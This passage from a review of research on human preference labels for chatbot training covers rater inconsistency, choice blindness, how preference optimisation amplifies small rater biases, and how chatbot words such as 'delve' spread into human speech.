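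Without that return to the scores, a person who picks up a phrase from a chatbot is in much the same position as one who picks it up from a newspaper. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish between recurrence, when a phrase keeps appearing, feedback, when earlier output affects what someone later writes or selects, and recursion, when the outcome of one cycle helps set the conditions for the next. If a rater's reading has changed one of her labels, that is feedback. Recursion requires the developer to train on labels like hers and release the resulting model to people who may become raters.

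They also suggest how familiarity could turn into preference. In their model, people judge new wording by standards that depend on what they have met before, so familiar wording comes to seem appropriate. This would explain why a rater might sincerely think the chatbot's style is better, rather than just recognise it. However, the paper is conceptual, and experiments would have to test whether exposure has this effect on raters.

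A preference that arises only because someone asked for it is not a looping effect on Hacking's account or on Khalidi's, because it requires no classification of people and no earlier model. It becomes part of ordinary causal feedback if the developer trains on it. A slight advantage for bullet points in side-by-side comparisons could lead a model to use them everywhere, and users could then pick up the habit from the model. But people who had never seen a chatbot would also show the original bias, so hiring raters without AI exposure would not remove it.

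## How asking for a preference shapes the answer

In the 1960s, survey researchers found that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. Psychologists then found that people often form an opinion while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly related, and many people's answers were no more consistent than random ones. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results change a great deal when people can answer "don't know", which raters can't do when they have to pick one of two answers.

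A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms during the task. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B and still rate B higher. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when they read about a 10% death rate instead of a 90% survival rate. The political scientist John Zaller thought that people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from the ones that come to mind at that moment. Such an answer does reflect something the person cares about, but another wording might have produced a different answer.

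Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to preference labels. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining labels from people who disagree but have done very little to check whether each label records a preference at all. They place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about the rater's values, through constructed preferences, which carry some, to genuine preferences, which carry the most. Raters can also misread the task, which produces labels that reflect only the faulty measurement. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and treat constructed preferences with caution while improving the question.

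Their diagnostics all involve asking more than once. A developer can repeat an item weeks later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's choices on several items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should stay the same throughout. But two raters could pass every test while judging different things, if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting. The tests also don't show where a preference came from. If a rater has developed a settled liking for bullet points through years of chatbot use, she will choose them consistently.

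### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their diagnostics on two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and some happened to score the same reply more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a rater inconsistent when her scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points.

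By this measure, PRISM raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In about half of those pairs, the two replies were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases, in which one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

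Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes included every case involving greetings or other small talk. They judged mainly by content, treating changing scores as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a reason why anyone would like or dislike the reply. The result for greetings therefore follows largely from the rule they used. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so their figures can't be used to estimate the share of non-attitudes among all labels.

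PluriHarms compared scores for three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to ask for the same thing in different words. Within these pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters was also more lenient, scoring requests 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's decision about which raters to trust can therefore change what its model learns to refuse.

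It's less clear which majority was right. Someone who gives almost everything 100 will look very consistent because her scores can't go any higher, which may explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Removing inconsistent raters may also remove people who sincerely take a more relaxed view. The researchers couldn't predict inconsistency from raters' demographics, politics or psychological traits, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring. They leave open whether filtering the labels would produce a better reward model.

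### Choices people do not recognise

Asking raters to explain their choices may not be a reliable check, because people can explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

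In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For half the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, a participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

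The 91% figure overstates how oblivious people were. The page showed a single answer without an A or B label, so participants could notice a swap only by remembering what they had read. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanation fitted the answer they had first chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it. In 42 cases the explanation drew on the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results by hand. People can also have a good reason for a choice and then forget which text they chose. The study gives developers reason to distrust written justifications, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary.

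People's mistaken beliefs about their own choices may also have lasting effects. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, false feedback about which face people had preferred influenced their later choices, and reversing people's answers on political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If labelling works the same way, a rater's record of past choices could influence her next ones. Wu did not follow participants over time, so the study can't show whether labelling changes preferences, a question Lambert and colleagues raised.

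In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset after reversing some of its labels. A computer picked these labels, mostly at random and independently of the participants' swapped choices. The average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers fell by half when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. But accuracy, the usual measure of how often the chosen answer scores higher, barely fell. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

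The difference follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, which gives a score gap of 2.2, and someone reverses 20% of the labels at random. A now wins 74% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. A still scores higher, so the accuracy test doesn't detect the change, even though the smaller gap trains the model much less strongly to prefer A.

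Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. A model trained on those same labels picked answers that scored 0.335 higher than a random choice. With half the labels reversed, the advantage disappeared, because such labels contain no information about which answer is better. But the scores that the model trained on them gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought that selection was working.

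### Errors that cancel and shifts that do not

Random mistakes weaken a preference in the data without favouring either answer, but a shift that affects raters in the same direction favours one of them. Suppose people are truly divided 50–50 between A and B. Chance will typically move A's share by about 5 percentage points with 100 labels, and by about half a point with 10,000. If the layout of the form makes everyone 3 points more likely to choose A, A's share will settle around 53%, however many labels the developer buys. With 100 labels, that shift is hard to distinguish from chance, but with 10,000 it looks like a well-established preference.

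A shift can change the overall result even if it affects only some of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, multiply the size of the shift by the fraction of labels it affects. If raters give a fifth of the labels under conditions that make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose answer A, A gains 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points overall. Starting from an even split, that produces a score gap of 0.12 between two answers that people like equally.

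They add that raters who work under the same conditions may make similar errors, so a developer may have less independent evidence than it appears. In their illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes estimates of that shift less certain. The numbers are hypothetical, and no one has measured such correlations among preference raters.

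People without an opinion can also err in the same direction. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson offered people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A developer can cancel this kind of bias by putting each answer on the left half the time. Randomisation can't cancel a habit such as choosing the longer answer when in doubt, because an answer's length is the same wherever it appears. The effects of instructions and question wording are even harder to cancel, since every rater usually gets the same ones. An AI suggestion shown beside every pair of answers would create the same problem.

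### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Some researchers have shifted raters' choices on purpose. Algorithms that learn from preferences rely on an assumed formula for how people choose, and researchers usually look for a formula that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose the way the formula assumes.

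The experiments used a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins, with a large reward for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths. Under one formula, called partial return, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under the other, called regret, they prefer the path that gives up less of the best score the vehicle could have achieved. Partial return can therefore favor a path that detours for a coin when regret favors the other path.

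To move people's choices towards each formula, the researchers displayed the relevant number beside each path, taught people to calculate it and choose by it, or only changed the question. They also tested whether people would carry the training over to a different game. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the formula.

| What the researchers changed | Formula | Comparison group | Influenced group |
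|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Trained people | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Trained people | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
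| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

The comparison groups mostly answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices about ten points towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose that way. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended formula.

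The groups were small, with about 40 people each in the displayed-numbers experiment and only nine or ten each in the others. The researchers also discarded many participants who misunderstood the game or paid too little attention, including 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment. They asked people trained in partial return which path had the highest score so far. Much of that group's shift could therefore simply be people doing as they were asked.

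This is a loop of the kind Giddens described. Researchers teach people a technical concept, then collect choices that the concept helped to produce. The choices fit the formula better, which makes the formula look like a better description of people. Laimann warned about this effect, but here the researchers meant people to change.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they are changing how people express what they want without changing what they want. An algorithm that interprets choices with the wrong formula will infer the wrong goals, so it helps if raters choose by the criterion the formula uses. The researchers could check this because they had set the game's true scoring themselves. In most of the experiments, the influenced choices more often yielded a reward function that made the vehicle play almost perfectly. Training people in partial return raised agreement with the formula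 by 22 points, but the algorithm still got poor results when it learned from their choices. The researchers put this down partly to gaps in the set of paths people compared. Better agreement with a formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will learn the right goal.

An obvious objection is that the training produced the match between people's choices and the rule, so the match is no evidence that the rule describes their preferences. The participants' reports support this objection. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, while those trained in partial return rated theirs at 4.2. Yet both groups' choices matched their formula about 75% of the time. A developer who saw only the choices could not have told which group agreed more with its rule.

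I would not want this kind of training judged by agreement alone.

In the game, the researchers could compare the result with a known goal, but nobody has the true scores for two poems about a goldfish. If new instructions make raters agree more about the poems, the instructions may have helped raters express their own taste or replaced it with the developer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their competing formulas largely coincide for single chatbot answers, and they expect the method to matter more for long tasks with many steps.

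Raters can also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions might unintentionally change how raters label answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use "rater state" for a person's mood, attention and emotional control while labelling. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and put off practical advice. If many raters worked under similar strain, training on their labels could push a chatbot toward that style.

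The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers and journalists have documented distress among content moderators and safety labellers, who may see violent material all day, with high quotas and little support. Much less is known about people who rank chatbot answers, although some of the conversations they rank concern abuse or self-harm, and the same contractors may supply both kinds of worker.

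Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that looks for traces of strain in what models write. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures, among other things, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it does so before suggesting help. If the hypothesis is right, validation should be strong on the distressing prompts and change little on the neutral ones. But a company could produce the same pattern on purpose by training its model to comfort people in distress.

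The paper does not test the audit on real raters. It sets out a pilot study on three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to check whether the measurements are reliable. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training, so even a positive result would show little about strain in human raters. A direct test would follow individual raters to see whether they favor validating answers more as they spend more hours on distressing material. That would require either private company records or an experiment that puts some raters under stress, which would need ethical review.

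## How training enlarges small preferences of raters

A tilt of a few percentage points among raters can have a noticeable effect on a finished chatbot, because developers train the model to score highly rather than to match the proportions in which raters chose. An answer that scores slightly better than its rival can replace it almost entirely.

### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

What holds the model back is the penalty for moving away from its starting point. The developer chooses the strength of this penalty, λ (lambda), which many papers call beta. The penalty on an answer is λ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. At the best compromise, score minus penalty is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one of them, the model could do better by writing that answer more often. Setting score minus penalty equal for answers A and B, and rearranging,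 gives the standard solution:

new odds = old odds × exp((rA - rB)/λ)

The odds are the number of times the model writes A for each time it writes B.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer with a heading, which makes the score difference 0.405. If the starting model uses a heading half the time and λ is 0.1, training raises the odds of a heading from 1 to exp(4.05), or about 57, so the trained model uses one 98% of the time.

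Dividing by 0.1 is the same as raising the raters' odds, 1.5, to the tenth power. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that DPO has the same solution and report that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. When λ is 0.1, a model trained on an 80% preference for one answer gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Without a penalty, the optimum is to give the top-scoring answer every time, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

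The result also depends on how often the starting model uses headings. If it used one in 1 of every 100 answers, the same 60% preference would raise that rate to 37%. If it used one in 1 of every 1,000, the rate would reach only about 5%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly derives that training hardly amplifies agreement with users if the starting model almost never or almost always agrees with them. Even at λ = 1, the model would reproduce the raters' 60% only if it started out using headings in half its answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this dependence on the starting model as a bias of the method.

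Exaggerating the majority view can be useful when raters disagree because of random error, since it cancels individual mistakes as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset and that much of this is probably such error. Exaggeration does harm when people differ in taste or hardly care. If raters chose one of two synonyms 55% of the time, at λ = 0.1 the model would use it 88% of the time. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for very short stories about a doctor and a relative, it frequently gave the doctor the same name, which is Dr. Amelia in both of the examples they print.

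All these percentages are illustrative and assume that two answers differ in only one respect, that the reward model matches raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, a heading contributes only a small part of an answer's score, and developers can stop training much earlier. Reward models can also give higher scores for features that raters don't prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of surface features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices but at -0.12 with people's.

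Habits can also spread beyond the setting where the developer rewarded them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, however, the word also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. Goblins then appeared in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't attribute the reward to human raters, so the case is evidence about the effects of rewards rather than raters' taste.

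### Do raters like the words chatbots overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback could explain why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They compared two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Meta trained the Base version only to predict text, then trained the Instruct version further, partly with DPO on preference labels.

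Juzek and Ward cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had Base and Instruct each continue from the first half. Each version produced more than two million words. They listed the words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base. "Underscore" rose from about 4 to 125 uses per million words. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, over 8,000%, but Base had used it only once or twice, so the exact figure means little.

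Most of the list looks sound. Of 814 words that Instruct used more often than Base, it used 813 more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list includes 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had linked to chatbots. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) used a different procedure and also found familiar examples such as "crucial". A few entries are accidents, such as "radar", which is listed because some of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on the subject while Base did not.

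To test whether people prefer these words, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored every version by how many listed words it contained, giving more weight to the words whose use had increased most. They threw out versions containing any of 21 notorious chatbot words, such as "realm", because readers might react against them. They made 30 pairs from the rest. Both texts in a pair described the same study at almost the same length, but one had many listed words and the other had few.

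The study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. The study excluded nearly half the participants for failing attention checks, rushing or completing too little, which left 4,039 choices. The remaining participants chose the text rich in listed words 52.4% of the time.

That corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1. Under the formula, a model that starts from even odds would produce the preferred option 72% of the time at λ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.01. Raters could therefore give a model an obvious habit through a preference too slight for them to notice, as Juzek and Ward suggest.

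The preference is less certain than it looks, though. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each remaining participant made about 19 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance test compares the 52.4% estimate with zero instead of 50%, the relevant comparison. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate 1.5 standard errors from an even split. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

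"Nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. People chose the text rich in listed words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. Earlier raters might have rewarded it before anyone associated it with chatbots, or Meta's raters might never have liked it and Instruct picked it up some other way. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and they say it needs more testing.

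### An earlier experiment with a mixed result

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did and that had become much more common in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious scientific reason. They had ChatGPT rewrite abstracts with either at least three of these words or none, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred.

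Over 607 choices, participants slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). They disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence and showed no clear preference in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward considered the result inconclusive. They thought some participants had become wary of "delve" and that forcing ChatGPT to use words like "surpasses" where they didn't belong had made some abstracts worse.

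The 2025 experiment solved the second problem by selecting from versions the model had written freely. But it dealt with wariness by leaving out the notorious words, so neither experiment shows that raters ever liked "delve".

### Other explanations for the words

Two findings count against the idea that models overuse these words because the words are common in their initial training text. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward found the words much rarer in scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. This can't rule the explanation out, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data. The Llama comparison is stronger evidence, because Base and Instruct share the same initial training.

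*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in overall style. Base models and their post-trained versions continued the same human-written openings. One detector classed 9.2% of the base models' texts as AI-written, compared with 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts. Different prompt formats explain part of the gap, but a large gap remained when three pairs of models received identical prompts.

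Some writers have suggested that raters brought "delve" from their own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in collections of English from different countries. But most of those collections hold only about a million words, and "delve" appeared less than once per million words in the 2020 abstracts, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

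Fine-tuning on example answers is a more serious alternative to preference training as an explanation for word overuse. Developers usually do this fine-tuning before preference training, and Llama Instruct went through both. Juzek and Ward argued in 2025 that such fine-tuning was not known to cause word overuse. Anand and colleagues could not tell which part of the further training had produced the style they measured.

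Some developers release a version of their model after each training stage, so researchers can examine what each stage changes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined these versions for two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Many of the models' distinctive habits, including stock openings and headings, became pronounced during fine-tuning on examples. Preference training then made the models' wording more similar, while later training as a whole strengthened some of their differences in form and weakened others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method, both narrowed a model's range of likely continuations after fine-tuning. It also found that the effect of each stage varied with the training recipe and the size of the model. On this evidence, example answers probably start many of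 the habits, and preference training enlarges some of them.

Nearly all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. This does not explain why models use them so much more than people do, but it may explain why raters would favour them. Raters tend to be young, and Juzek and Ward suggest that chatbots may be speeding up an ordinary change in language between generations. (Whether the words have since moved from chatbots into people's speech is a separate question.)

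Raters may also treat fancy words as a sign of quality. A rater working quickly through unfamiliar abstracts can spot "intricate" sooner than she can check an argument, so her label may reflect this shortcut rather than a liking for the word. Juzek and Ward discarded the fastest responses, where the shortcut should be most common, so their experiments may understate it. Familiarity could also influence raters, since *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which annotators preferred familiar text. Giving raters more time might weaken the shortcut, but it wouldn't remove a preference for familiar text or a generation's taste in words.

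### Raters can reward only what the model offers

Raters normally see only answers from the developer's own models, so preference training can't introduce a style those models never use. A style with odds of zero before training still has odds of zero afterward, however large the score difference.

A strong habit also leaves raters few chances to choose against it. If a model uses headings in half its answers, half of all random pairs will contain one answer with a heading and one without. Once it uses headings in 98% of its answers, only about 4% of pairs will. If raters then grew tired of headings, about 400 of every 10,000 labels would bear directly on the change, instead of 5,000. The typical chance error in the measured preference would rise from 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Each round of training usually starts from a recent model, so the habit from one round sets the starting odds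 for the next. What happens over many rounds depends on how the raters change.

The model's answers also determine which features appear together. Suppose raters care only about usefulness, and the model puts headings in 60% of its more useful answers and 40% of its less useful ones. When only one answer in a pair has headings, that answer will be the more useful one 69% of the time, so the labels will look like a 69% preference for headings. A reward model that can recognise usefulness may correctly attribute the labels to usefulness. Otherwise it will reward headings, and training will enlarge a preference that no rater had. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that preference training can strongly amplify unwanted biases when they tend to occur in a model's better answers.

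A developer could offer raters more variety by adding answers from other companies' models, though this would help more with some habits than others. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models and found that differences in their use of lists shrank by about 40% between 2024 and 2026, while those in vocabulary and in how they end an answer grew. The added answers would therefore give raters more choice in wording than in whether an answer uses a list.

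## How chatbot wording enters human speech

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and a single model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months. The model used "delve" and a few dozen other words far more than people do, probably in part because of how OpenAI trained it. Millions of people were reading the same unusual vocabulary at the same time, so researchers could check whether readers pick up a chatbot's wording.

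### Why researchers turned to speech

Words typical of AI have become more common in writing. Pew Research Center counted a list of them on web pages and found that they rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26 at the start of 2026. But someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph puts "delve" on the web without having chosen the word. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, use the term "human-authorship indeterminacy" for this problem, in which a reader can no longer assume that a person wrote a given text.

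Unscripted conversation is more useful than lectures for studying this effect, because speakers have to find the words themselves, while a lecturer may be reading notes that a chatbot wrote. Anderson and colleagues therefore used conversational podcasts. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) also used them. A podcast guest who says "delve" may have picked it up from a colleague or an article rather than directly from ChatGPT, but either way the word has become part of the guest's own speech.

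### Predicting speech without ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues first measured which words ChatGPT favours. They gave human-written scientific abstracts to three GPT models and asked them to polish, improve or clarify the text. For each word, they compared the odds that an abstract contained it before and after editing:

GPT score = ln(odds in edited abstracts / odds in original abstracts)

A word that appears in 1 of every 1,000 original texts and 50 of every 1,000 edited versions would score about 4. "Delve" scored above 4, higher than any other word.

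They then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026, and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking and didn't sound scripted. To train a classifier to recognize scripted speech, three research assistants listened to clips from 399 episodes and scored them by how often speakers hesitated, repeated themselves or said things like "um". The classifier was about 90% accurate on episodes set aside for testing. After filtering, 824,634 episodes remained, or 737,083 hours of talk. The researchers transcribed all of them with the same software, because YouTube's transcripts show a sudden increase in "um" around May 2020 that probably reflects a change in YouTube's software.

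"Delve" might have become more common after 2022 even without ChatGPT. To estimate what would have happened, Yakura and colleagues used a *synthetic control*, which in this case is a weighted mix of other words, called donors, whose combined frequency matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

The donors had to be words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The researchers also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people began to say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" would become rarer, and a prediction that relied on it would be too low. From the remaining words they took the 100 whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" over the previous six years, and a computer chose the weights that best reproduced its history:

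prediction for month t = w1·x1(t) + w2·x2(t) + … + w100·x100(t)

Each x is the share of that month's episodes containing one donor word, on a logarithmic scale. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For science and technology podcasts, the largest weights were for "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). These words are unrelated in meaning to "delve", but their weighted mix rose and fell with it before November 2022. The weights stay fixed after that, so the mix gives an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

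The method assumes that ChatGPT did not change how often people use the donor words. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee this, since ChatGPT could slightly affect all language. They argue that even then, the gap would show people moving towards words ChatGPT favours, relative to words it treats neutrally.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" differed from the prediction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The earlier period is 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, roughly December 2023 to May 2024.

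| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | -15% (-35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (-5 to +75) | -11% (-40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | -30% (-50 to +3) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (-15 to +32) | -35% (-57 to -7) |
| Sports | -7% (-40 to +41) | -38% (-68 to +13) |

The rise is clear only in science and technology. To check whether chance could easily produce this rise, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 100 donor words in place of "delve". None departed as far from its prediction after the release, relative to how well the prediction had fitted before it. Removing the ten channels that used "delve" most made almost no difference. The rise is borderline in business podcasts and uncertain in education, and there is no sign of one in sports. This is roughly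 the order one would expect if people in technical fields had read the most chatbot prose, but the researchers did not measure how much any speaker used ChatGPT.

A change in one word could be due to chance, so the researchers ran the same analysis on 3,535 words from the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common than predicted, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common than predicted, two of them clearly. The typical word in this group peaked at about 50% above its prediction. They also repeated the analysis with made-up, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, and found no similar acceleration at any of the 28 dates whose follow-up period ended before the real release.

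Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. This might simply be because readers can copy only the words they see. If so, chatbots could add to people's vocabulary more easily than shrink it.

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that looking at word distributions was the right method at this stage of the technology. But population-wide word counts can't link one person's speech to that person's chatbot use.

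### Picking up a chatbot's words in one session

Yakura and colleagues tested this connection in an experiment with 496 people, nearly all of whom had used a chatbot before. In each of 12 rounds, participants questioned a chatbot to work out which of six pictures it had been given, then described the correct picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", with the word chosen at random for each participant. In their descriptions, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. They could also use both or neither.

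Participants next spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. In a final task, they saw a picture with both words and chose the word they would prefer to use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

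The final task resembles preference labelling, because people chose one of two options. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 63% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.53. If raters had all learned the same word from the same model, they might favour it to a similar degree when two answers were otherwise equal. But answers usually differ in many ways, so a single word would seldom decide the choice.

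The delay was also very short. The researchers call the effect entrenchment, meaning that repetition has made a word a lasting part of someone's vocabulary. But people often reuse a conversation partner's words for a while, and this experiment followed them for only one session. The effect survived a three-minute distraction, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone was still saying "mug" a week later.

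Two features of the game may have made the effect larger than in ordinary chatbot use. The chatbot kept using its own word even when a participant had just used the other one. Participants also described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have reused the chatbot's words because those words seemed to be the game's vocabulary. This second concern applies less to the preference question, which produced a smaller effect.

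### A smaller study and a more cautious conclusion

Anderson and colleagues compared podcasts from before 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. They chose 17 popular shows, mostly about science and technology, and took the same number of episodes from each show for both periods. The 1,326 episodes contain 22.1 million words. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, 20 appeared in the transcripts. Together, these became about 23% more common. A set of synonyms became about 3% more common, an increase that could easily be chance.

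Use of five words, including "surpass" and "boast", rose significantly. "Realm" and "crucial" fell significantly, by 18% and 25%. "Delve" rose by 47%, but the rise was not significant.

The 47% rise in "delve" that Anderson and colleagues found is close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues reported for science and technology podcasts. The main difference between the studies is the amount of data. At the rates Anderson and colleagues give, their transcripts contain only about 30 uses of "delve" from before 2022 and 50 from after. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten. Their result is too uncertain to confirm a rise, but it isn't evidence against one.

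The two studies also cover different periods. Anderson and colleagues averaged over 2023 to 2025, which includes months when "delve" was already in decline, whereas Yakura and colleagues measured the 44% close to the word's peak. In the smaller study, the mix of speakers also changed, although the number of episodes did not. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so the habits of one host and his guests had more effect on the results after ChatGPT's release.

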